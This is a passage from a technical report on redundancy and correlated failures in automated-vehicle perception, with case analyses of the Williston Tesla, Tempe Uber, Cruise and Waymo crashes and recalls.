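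In the counts from Cao and colleagues, the correlation between camera and lidar misses is 0.40 overall and 0.16 within 10 metres. The invented example with 1% hard cases has a correlation of 0.41, so it is not extreme.

### The argument for separate channels

One response to shared misses is to put the sensors in separate channels. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) criticises the usual design, which combines camera, radar and lidar in a single channel. Their fields of view overlap, but the channel needs all of them to build an accurate picture, so mud on the front camera can make the whole picture unreliable. The alternative is two complete channels, each good enough to drive safely without the other.

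Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, has promoted this design as "True Redundancy", with one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. Part of the appeal is that each channel needs only moderate reliability, which is far easier to test. If each channel misses one hazard in 10,000 and the misses are independent, only one in 100 million gets past both.

The reply is that this arithmetic tolerates almost no correlation. For two channels with the same small miss rate *p* and an error correlation *ρ*, Gottschalk and colleagues derive

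*P*(both miss) ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

If each channel misses one hazard in 10,000 and the correlation between their misses is only 0.01, both miss about one hazard in a million, a hundred times more than the one in 100 million that independence predicts. At a correlation of 0.16, the figure for nearby objects in the camera and lidar data, both would miss about one in 60,000. This last rate is only an illustration, because correlations may change as detectors improve. A developer who relies on the one-in-100-million figure must show that the correlation is close to zero, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

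Sensors that work on different physical principles do not guarantee a low correlation between the filters' failures. Littlewood and colleagues point out that using different sensors protects against physical sensor failures but not against design faults in the software that processes the data. Two teams may both have overlooked people lying on the road, whatever sensors they use. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly concludes that different sensor principles can often minimise the common factors in functional insufficiencies but cannot entirely eliminate them.

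Faults that arise before sensor data are fused can also affect several channels. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of wrong calibration, which shifts the sensors' measurements relative to each other while every sensor still appears healthy. Frozen or delayed frames can also corrupt the data. Separate channels avoid some of these problems, but not if they share a clock or a calibration procedure.

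Even with a correlation of 0.16, two channels miss about a sixth as many hazards as one, so a second channel still helps. The 2020 paper also argues that only sensing failures that could lead to a safety incident should count. By that standard, many of the joint misses in the nuScenes data are harmless. Both detectors missed over half of the objects beyond 50 metres, but few of those objects would have needed an immediate response. It is therefore more useful to compare which dangerous conditions each channel can handle. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) similarly recommends that engineers judge redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

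### A better driver with a less effective monitor

Developers keep retraining the primary system, and each new version makes different mistakes. The safety monitor often uses a different sensor and much simpler software, which seems likely to give it the opposite weaknesses. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested how retraining the primary system affects a monitor that stays the same.

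The experiment used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single neural network, the *controller*, turned sensor data into steering and braking commands. It learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The monitor used no machine learning. It tracked obstacles across two consecutive scans from a simulated lidar that the controller did not use, to estimate their relative speed, and braked if the car was getting too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

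The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled one or both numbers.

Every run took place twice. In the first, the controller drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, while the simulator recorded its actions. The second run replayed the same actions with the monitor watching, but allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. Without this restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard at all. The pairing lets the researchers calculate coverage directly:

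coverage = crashes the monitor prevented ÷ crashes the controller caused without it

The whole vehicle's crash rate is then the controller's own crash rate multiplied by (1 − coverage). The clearest comparison is between C2 and the more thoroughly trained C5. Crash rates in the table are per kilometre.

| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | Coverage with C2 | Coverage with C5 | C2 + monitor | C5 + monitor |
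|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| More vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| More of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

Without the monitor, the vehicle crashed less often with C5 than with C2 at every traffic level, but with the monitor, it crashed more often with C5. In the heavier traffic, C5 alone caused 26% fewer crashes than C2, but the monitor failed to prevent 40% of C5's crashes, compared with 25% of C2's. As a result, the vehicle's crash rate with the monitor was 18% higher with C5 than with C2.

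The difficulty model explains how this can happen. Training removed many of the controller's mistakes, but apparently more of those the monitor could have corrected than of those it couldn't. The remaining mistakes were harder for the monitor on average, so it corrected a smaller share of them even though its software had not changed.

An engineer who measured coverage with C2 and assumed it still held for C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the traffic levels, 39% below the observed rate of 0.174. Developers who retrain a network would therefore have to test it together with its monitor after every change, which is much more work than testing each part once.

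Some of the training made the vehicle safer. With the monitor, C5 crashed clearly less often than C1, the least trained version, which had an average crash rate of 0.256. The monitor also made every version safer, although the experiment's design guaranteed this result, because the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them by braking needlessly.

The simulated car was also very immature. Even C5 crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres when it drove alone in default traffic, and all five versions came from one course of training. Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is in real vehicles. Mature systems might show it less, because their developers have more chances to find and fix shared weaknesses, or more, because the mistakes that remain after long training are likely to be unusually hard ones.

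### How much joint failures matter

Joint failures could be strongly correlated and still cause few accidents, if other failures are much more common. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, using a mathematical model of a whole vehicle. The vehicle moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 15 metres per second and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The researchers used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often the vehicle changes state.

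In this model, perception either detects a hazard as soon as it appears or overlooks it for a short time. The *driving policy*, which here includes planning and the safety monitors, must then respond. A joint failure occurs when perception is late and the policy fails to recover, so the model does not cover two sensors that miss the same object.

In one set of runs, perception missed one hazard in 1,000 and the policy was perfect whenever it received a detection in time. After 9,100 hours of driving, the probability of a serious accident was about 0.1%. In another set, perception was perfect and the policy failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵, which gave a probability of 1.2%. These results do not show that policy is the weaker part of real vehicles, because the two failure settings are not directly comparable: one is a probability per hazard and the other a rate over time.

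A further study combined the failures, and its results fell into two groups, one with a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁶ for hazards detected in time and one with 10⁻⁵. Within each group, changing the failure rate after late detection by a factor of 100 hardly affected the accident probability. The researchers conclude that accident probability depends mainly on the policy's ordinary failure rate and that simultaneous failures matter little. However, the groups also differed in how often perception overlooked a hazard, so the policy alone does not explain the difference between them.

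Joint failures had a small effect largely because of the numbers chosen. Perception overlooked at most one hazard in 10,000, a rate Popov and colleagues describe as quite small given the measured reliability of real systems. In the group with the higher policy failure rate, the policy was at most 100 times as likely to fail after a late detection as after a timely one. If each situation lasted equally long, late detections would add only about 1% to the accidents. If perception instead overlooked one hazard in 100, late detections would add about as many accidents as the policy's ordinary failures.

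The combined study also assumes that perception always detects an overlooked hazard before it can cause an accident. It therefore excludes the worst case of a gap, in which every filter misses a pedestrian until the collision.

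## What did the Williston and Tempe crashes show?

US investigators have documented two fatal crashes in enough detail to show how each hazard got past the filters that could have stopped the vehicle. In 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla drove under a truck that was turning across its path. In 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The Tesla had only driver assistance, so its driver had to keep watching the road. The Uber vehicle was a prototype that drove itself along mapped routes while an employee supervised. Investigators did not attribute either crash to a broken part.

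### Williston: two sensors that had to agree

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a divided highway when an oncoming truck turned left across its lanes. The car went under the semitrailer, which tore off the car's roof, and the car's driver died. The weather was clear, the road was dry and the sun was high behind the car. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, was controlling speed and steering. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

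The car's data contain no record that its software identified the truck as either a moving or a stationary object. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both switched on, but neither activated. Investigators recovered images from the car's camera, but none from the crash, so they could not check what the camera had recorded.

The design of the braking system is better documented. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the car braked automatically only if its camera and radar agreed on a target, which puts the two sensors in series. Neither sensor was well suited to detecting a crossing truck. The camera's Mobileye chip classified targets using a large set of images of the rears of vehicles, and the side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that set. Engineers had designed the radar to detect vehicles moving along the same line as the car.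 NHTSA adds that designers of such classification software aim to avoid false braking.

Tesla likewise told the agency that it had designed the system to detect slow, decelerating and stopped vehicles facing the same general direction as the car, and had validated it for front-to-rear collisions.

NHTSA asked a dozen other manufacturers, and up to model year 2016 none of them had designed emergency braking for crossing vehicles either. In an earlier research project's tests, the braking system usually recognised a crossing target very late or not at all. The project's engineers thought it would be difficult to brake for these crashes without causing more false braking. NHTSA then tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. Both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a crossing target. The agency closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect.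 In ISO 21448 terms, the Tesla's weakness against crossing vehicles was a functional insufficiency, and the turning truck was the triggering condition.

### What the companies said about Williston

Tesla's public statements went further than the official findings. *Death in Tesla using autopilot function* (Shelley, 2016) quotes the company's first blog post, which stated that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Tesla soon added a second cause, saying in a statement in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system* that the trailer's radar signature would have looked much like an overhead sign's.

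Mobileye and Tesla disagreed about what the car's emergency braking could do. Mobileye said that emergency braking at the time was only for rear-end collisions. Tesla replied that since January 2016 its software had braked for anything that interrupted the view of the road surface ahead, if a consistent radar signature confirmed it. If so, the car could in principle have braked for the trailer, which is hard to reconcile with the narrower purpose Tesla described to NHTSA.

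Later that July, Tesla briefed US Senate staff in private. According to an unnamed source in *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016), Tesla's engineers had two main theories. Either the camera and radar had both missed the trailer, or the camera had missed it and the computer had judged the radar signal to be false. The Las Vegas Sun also reported from the briefing that the car may "tune out" bridges and signs to avoid false braking.

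Only the second theory involves a filter removing a hazard that a sensor had measured. The missing record fits both theories, because the software could have rejected the radar return before logging any object. The claim that the radar detected the trailer and the software discounted it therefore remains only a company theory. Officials did find that the car needed both sensors to agree before braking, so the camera's miss alone was enough to prevent it.

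### Why radar software rejects stationary objects

If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its radar shows an object ahead approaching at 30 metres per second, the object is standing still. Most of these objects are harmless, such as signs, bridges and scraps of metal. Fortune (2016) reported that the bottom of a drinks can may produce a radar return like that of a large, dangerous object. A trailer crossing at roughly a right angle hardly moves along the radar's line of sight, so its return resembles that of a bridge.

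Height would distinguish the two, but car radars of that period measured it poorly. In a September 2016 blog post, preserved as Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*, Tesla explained that a car often appears to be about to hit a sign above a rise in the road or a bridge above a dip. By the time the car is close enough to tell whether it will pass underneath, it is too late to brake.

Designers tended to ignore stationary radar returns unless another sensor confirmed them. Philip Koopman, a researcher on automated-vehicle safety, told Carrier Management that typical radars cannot distinguish well between a road sign and a stopped vehicle, and that braking for everything would cause endless false alarms. More than 80 Nissan Rogue drivers had complained of unintended emergency braking. Tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, found the opposite problem in several cars, which struggled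 with stationary objects. One difficult case was the *cut-out*, in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle.

Tesla responded in 2016 by making radar a primary sensor that could trigger braking without the camera. The new software compared successive radar snapshots, taken a tenth of a second apart, to separate real objects from stray reflections, according to Electrek. Tesla's cars would record the places where radar alone would have made them brake but the driver carried on safely. The company planned to use these records to build a "whitelist" of harmless signs and bridges. It would not let the cars brake on radar alone until it could tell from the data that false braking would be rare.

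A whitelist could create a new gap. If a truck stopped beneath a whitelisted bridge, its radar return would come from a place recorded as having a harmless object. It is unclear whether Tesla's software could distinguish the truck from the bridge.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the update would have prevented crashes like the one at Williston, according to Inverse's *Radar in Tesla's Autopilot Update will See Beyond Human Eyes*. Nobody tested that claim in public. The NTSB later investigated another Tesla, a Model 3 on Autopilot, that hit a semitrailer crossing a Florida highway. Its hardware and software differed from those of the Williston car, so the crash does not directly refute Musk's claim, but the same kind of crash still happened after the update.

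### Driver assistance and the Tesla investigations since then

Mobileye announced in 2016 that its systems would start detecting vehicles turning across a car's path in 2018, and that Euro NCAP would include such cases in its ratings from 2020. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, relying on cameras alone. Camera detections no longer needed confirmation from a radar that discounted stationary objects, but the cars also had no radar to detect what the cameras missed. Needless braking continued. WardsAuto quotes a driver who reported his car braking heavily for no apparent reason dozens of times in five months.

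NHTSA is now investigating how Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, performs when its cameras are impaired. FSD still requires supervision. When Tesla dropped radar, it added a monitor meant to detect glare, fog or dust in front of the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor either did not detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes that emerged from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These look like joint failures with a shared cause, because the monitor failed to detect the same glare or dust that impaired the driving software. By Tesla's analysis, an improved monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes.

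In March 2026 the agency upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). This step typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone.

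Other federal inquiries into Tesla have less to do with missed obstacles. One began in October 2025 after 58 reports of FSD running red lights or breaking other traffic rules (Xinhua, in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026). In autumn 2026, NHTSA also opened an audit of how Tesla certified its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and began assessing a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further deadly crashes from federal filings. Redactions in such filings make it hard for outsiders to judge perception's role.

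### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of detections

In the Tempe crash, the sensors detected the hazard early. On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's modified Volvo SUV was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a lit, dry road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The SUV hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and she died at the scene.

The vehicle had a roof-mounted lidar, eight radars and a ring of cameras, and it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence of classifications, the first from radar and the rest from lidar.

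| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
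| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a *goal* that depended on its class. If the software classed an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle or bicycle, it usually assigned the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other". It treated such an object as static and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was already directly in the SUV's path.

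The woman's past positions showed her moving sideways, which could have corrected a wrong goal. But each time the software changed her class, it stopped using those positions to predict her path. This kind of reset can also keep a tracker from confirming an object. Whenever the class stayed the same for a moment, the software began to build a new history and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, but then the class changed again. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction placed her outside the SUV's path.

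Classifying the woman correctly might not have been enough either, because the software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it could predict a path for them from their measured speed, but only while it continually classed them as pedestrians, which it never did with this woman. The NTSB concluded that the design made no allowance for jaywalking.

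At 1.5 seconds before impact, the woman was partly in the SUV's lane, and the software planned to steer around her on the right. That plan made sense for a static object, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds, the SUV could no longer steer around her, and the software first registered an emergency.

### Action suppression

Uber had restricted how the vehicle could respond to an emergency. It defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a *jerk* above 5 m/s³. Jerk is how quickly braking builds up, so at this limit the vehicle needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

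In an emergency, the software started *action suppression*, a one-second period in which it withheld braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but received no alert when it began. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which could make the vehicle swerve or brake violently for no reason.

If the danger persisted after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

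Together, these rules almost prevented hard braking for a real obstacle that stayed in place. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s is 25 metres from a stationary object. It must decelerate at 8 m/s² to stop in time, which counts as an emergency. After a second of suppression, it is 5 metres away and would need 40 m/s². The limits were already too low before the delay, so the software could brake hard after it only if the object had moved or the first estimate had been wrong.

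At Tempe, suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert sounded and the software planned a gentle slowdown, but the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and it is unclear whether the slowdown had begun.

### What braking could still have done

The NTSB's recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much earlier braking would have slowed the SUV. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was moving at 19.3 m/s and was about 22.3 metres from the point of collision. Under constant deceleration *a* over a distance *d*, its speed would fall from *v*₀ to √(*v*₀² − 2*ad*). Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would therefore have reduced the impact speed to √(372 − 312), or about 7.8 m/s.

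With the jerk limit, the SUV's deceleration after *t* seconds is 5*t* m/s², and it has lost 2.5*t*² m/s of speed. It would reach the woman after 1.23 seconds, having slowed by just 3.8 m/s.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated speed at the collision point |
|---|---|
| What happened (recorded) | 17.4 m/s (39 mph) |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ | 15.5 m/s (35 mph) |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 20 m/s³ | 10.4 m/s (23 mph) |
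| 7 m/s² at once | 7.8 m/s (17 mph) |
| 9.0 m/s² at once, the most the road and tyres allowed | Stops just short |

The estimates leave out the time that real brakes need to respond and the gentle slowing already under way for a planned turn. Including the slowing would lower the second figure to about 14 m/s. Slower travel would also have given the woman a little more time to walk clear.

Removing action suppression alone would have changed little, because with the original jerk limit the SUV would have hit the woman before its braking reached the permitted 7 m/s². Removing the jerk limit as well would have cut the impact energy to about a fifth.

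The same figures show how much the earlier prediction errors mattered. The SUV needed about 42 metres to stop within both of Uber's limits, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. It had detected the woman 3.4 seconds earlier. Even 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that a bicycle would travel along the next lane, a correct prediction could have led to an ordinary stop without action suppression. The software recognised the danger too late for such a stop.

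### Volvo's disabled emergency brake

The SUV came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber designed its system to turn both off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between competing commands.

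Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on. It ran 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle, because her movement affects the result. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations, usually because slowing down gave her time to walk past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors. The SUV was travelling at 43 to 44 mph when the pedestrian brake would have activated, and Volvo had specified the brake for speeds up to 43 mph. Still, the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without fully replacing it.

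### Uber's changes and the simulated rerun

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the severity of a collision. It had also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the object's class changed. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on how to handle competing brake commands, so that Volvo's emergency brake could stay on.

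At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the crash's sensor data through its September 2018 software to estimate what difference the changes would have made. The new version correctly classified the woman at a distance of about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross the SUV's path and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

The old software had detected her more than a second earlier than that, so the improvement came from classification and prediction, not from earlier detection. But Uber ran the test itself, on the crash that had prompted the changes. The rerun cannot show how the software would handle a different pedestrian, or how much keeping the past positions contributed, since the new version also contained other changes.

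Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression, but it had tested only at speeds up to 25 mph. Stopping from 45 mph takes more than three times the distance of stopping from 25 mph, so the software must decide whether to brake for objects that are much further away, when there is less evidence that they are real.

### The operator as the last filter

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or make the impact less severe. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's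 insufficient oversight of testing.

For Williston, the NTSB likewise named human failures: the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation, led to fatal Tesla crash* reports that the inattention came from overreliance on automation, which the car's design permitted. In 37 minutes of Autopilot use on that trip, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

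The probable cause explains why nobody intervened, but the vehicle needed someone to intervene because of its filters. At Tempe, official findings directly support much of this explanation based on filters. The NTSB criticised how Uber managed the software's known inability to classify and predict such a pedestrian, the ban on braking to reduce a collision's severity, and the loss of Volvo's emergency brake. Treating these as parts of one gap is an inference, and the parts did not matter equally. Better prediction, Volvo's brake or an attentive operator could each probably have prevented the death, but removing action suppression alone probably could not have.

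The operator was not an independent filter either. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. She had completed this route 73 times with the vehicle driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Uber relied on her most in rare emergencies, after long stretches of uneventful driving had given her little reason to watch the road.

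## What do robotaxi crashes and recalls since 2023 show?

Much of the public evidence about robotaxis since 2023 comes from recall filings, which the companies write themselves and send to NHTSA. These recalls are usually software updates, which Waymo had often finished installing before it filed. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but in six filings from 2024 to 2026 Waymo left it blank or entered "NR", for "not reported". Outsiders can therefore often learn which hazard a vehicle failed to avoid, but not which filter was responsible.

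A filing is direct evidence of a gap if it lists several protections that could each have prevented the crash. The clearest example is Waymo's recall after one of its robotaxis hit a utility pole.

### The pole in the alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole. The collision damaged the vehicle but injured nobody. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company stated that such a collision could occur if all of these conditions held:

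- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path.
- There was no other object near the pole that the vehicle would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score. The name suggests that it estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, which would let a vehicle drive over a plastic bag instead of braking for it. If so, the perception system detected the pole but rated it as harmless to hit.

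The pole in the vehicle's path was the hazard, and the other conditions were missing protections. Either a mapped road edge or a high score could have kept the vehicle away from the pole, and even a parked car beside it could have prevented the collision by chance. The vehicle hit the pole only because all of these protections were missing at once.

The map error and the damage-score error were probably not independent. On most streets, a kerb separates poles from traffic. In an alley, a pole may stand on the paved surface with no kerb beside it, which puts it within a vehicle's reach and also makes the map more likely to be missing an edge there. Kerbs may also have hidden the problem with the damage score. If the map keeps vehicles away from nearly all poles, a wrong score rarely matters, and engineers have little reason to notice it. The recall covers software going back to March 2022,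 more than two years before the crash.

The pole recall stemmed partly from a mapping error, a departure from the design rather than a component working as designed, because the map lacked a hard edge that Waymo's own specifications called for near poles. The low damage score looks more like a functional insufficiency. Waymo does not explain why the pole received that score, so it is unclear whether other hard objects could also have received low scores. Waymo updated the software's response to poles and added the missing edges to the map.

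### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The Cruise crash involved more filters and had far worse consequences. On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and knocked her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped briefly, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over. She was severely injured.

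Cruise commissioned an outside investigation, which published a partly redacted technical report. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report's scattered timelines into one. The main events follow, with times relative to the robotaxi's impact.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one |
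| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −2.0 | The software drops her track, then classifies and tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.41 | A collision checker predicts an imminent collision |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software sends steering and braking commands |
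| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts it into a degraded mode, in which it slows to a stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi's software had tracked the pedestrian for 36 seconds before it dropped the track, and its camera had captured the Nissan hitting her. When she entered the robotaxi's lane, the software had no reliable track of her. It braked because it detected "occupied space", an unclassified obstacle that it treated as possibly a person.

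But it responded late. According to the investigation, braking at −0.78 seconds would have avoided her completely. The robotaxi was then moving at 8.2 metres per second, so stopping within 6.6 metres would have taken a deceleration of about 5.2 m/s², or 6.9 m/s² if the brakes needed 0.2 seconds to respond. Both are feasible on a dry road. The software sent its commands about half a second later, when the robotaxi had already covered about two-thirds of that distance. An unbroken track would have given the software an earlier reason to brake, though the timeline does not establish that it would have saved that half-second.

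Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the software to track a person through such a collision. Koopman replies that the warning signs came earlier, since the software had detected that a pedestrian had stopped in a traffic lane with a car approaching her. The outside investigators accepted that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

A fault in prediction and planning, separate from the lost detections, also contributed to the crash. The robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The acceleration also left less time to respond to what happened next.

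### How the lost track led to the dragging

The lost track also affected what the robotaxi did after the impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a *collision detection subsystem* that determines whether the vehicle should stay where it is or pull out of traffic, based on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The subsystem wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and directed the vehicle to pull over.

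The software relied on tracking information from just before the collision to locate the impact. By then it had no steady track of the pedestrian, and the robotaxi's own body hid much of her from the lidar. The tracker and the collision detector were therefore in series, and the tracker's miss degraded the information that reached the detector, as happened with the radar filters that Brühl and colleagues tested. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

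The robotaxi also missed several later chances to stop. It stood still for only about a twentieth of a second, too briefly for remote staff to intervene. They connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the vehicle was already pulling over. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, so the vehicle did not react to a detection that could have revealed a trapped person.

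A check for a different problem ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the vehicle's movement, which made the left front wheel spin, and the software treated the spin as a fault in the vehicle's motion. Without that check, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, and Koopman discusses the crash in terms of functional insufficiencies. The sources directly document a lost track, a late response to unclassified space, a misread impact and an untracked detection of legs. Calling this sequence one gap is an inference, but a strong one, because the sources also document how the lost track affected the later decision.

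Cruise recalled 950 software systems and updated only the collision detection subsystem. The company said a robotaxi with the update would have stayed still after the first stop, which would have prevented the dragging. The filing describes no change to the tracking or the late braking.

Cruise also described the triggering condition as a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Remote staff who watched the collision video saw her on the bonnet, and Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on it before the robotaxi ran her over. If he is right, the filing's description may be too narrow. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The range is wide because such rare combinations are hard to measure.

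Another reason to be cautious about company accounts is that, as Koopman notes, Cruise did not volunteer that its robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian.

### The towed truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup's trailing wheels were turned, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi approached from behind in that lane and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

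Waymo recalled 444 vehicles and stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that the software may have wrongly predicted the towed vehicle's movement. Software can only predict the movement of something it has detected, so the failure was apparently in prediction rather than detection, as at Tempe.

It is less clear why nothing else stopped the robotaxis as they approached a large, solid object. A late check might have used the same wrong prediction or recognised the danger too late to brake. Waymo mentions neither possibility in its filing, so the filing is evidence of a prediction error but not of a gap between filters.

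The second collision is still informative because robotaxis that run the same software share its weaknesses, so the second vehicle gets no independent chance to handle a situation correctly. A rare triggering condition that stays on the road can therefore cause several failures in a row as more of the fleet passes.

### Gates and chains

Waymo's recall over gates and chains covered 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked about seven collisions with such barriers since December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. None of the 16 caused an injury.

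Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the vehicles detected the barriers "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection". This wording allows for at least three problems. The sensors or detectors might have missed a chain, a later filter might have discarded a chain that a detector had found, or the planner might have received a correct detection and still driven on.

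A gap between filters is plausible here because a chain across a driveway returns few lidar points and may fit none of a detector's classes, while the map shows an open lane through it. But Waymo reports no evidence that these weaknesses caused the collisions.

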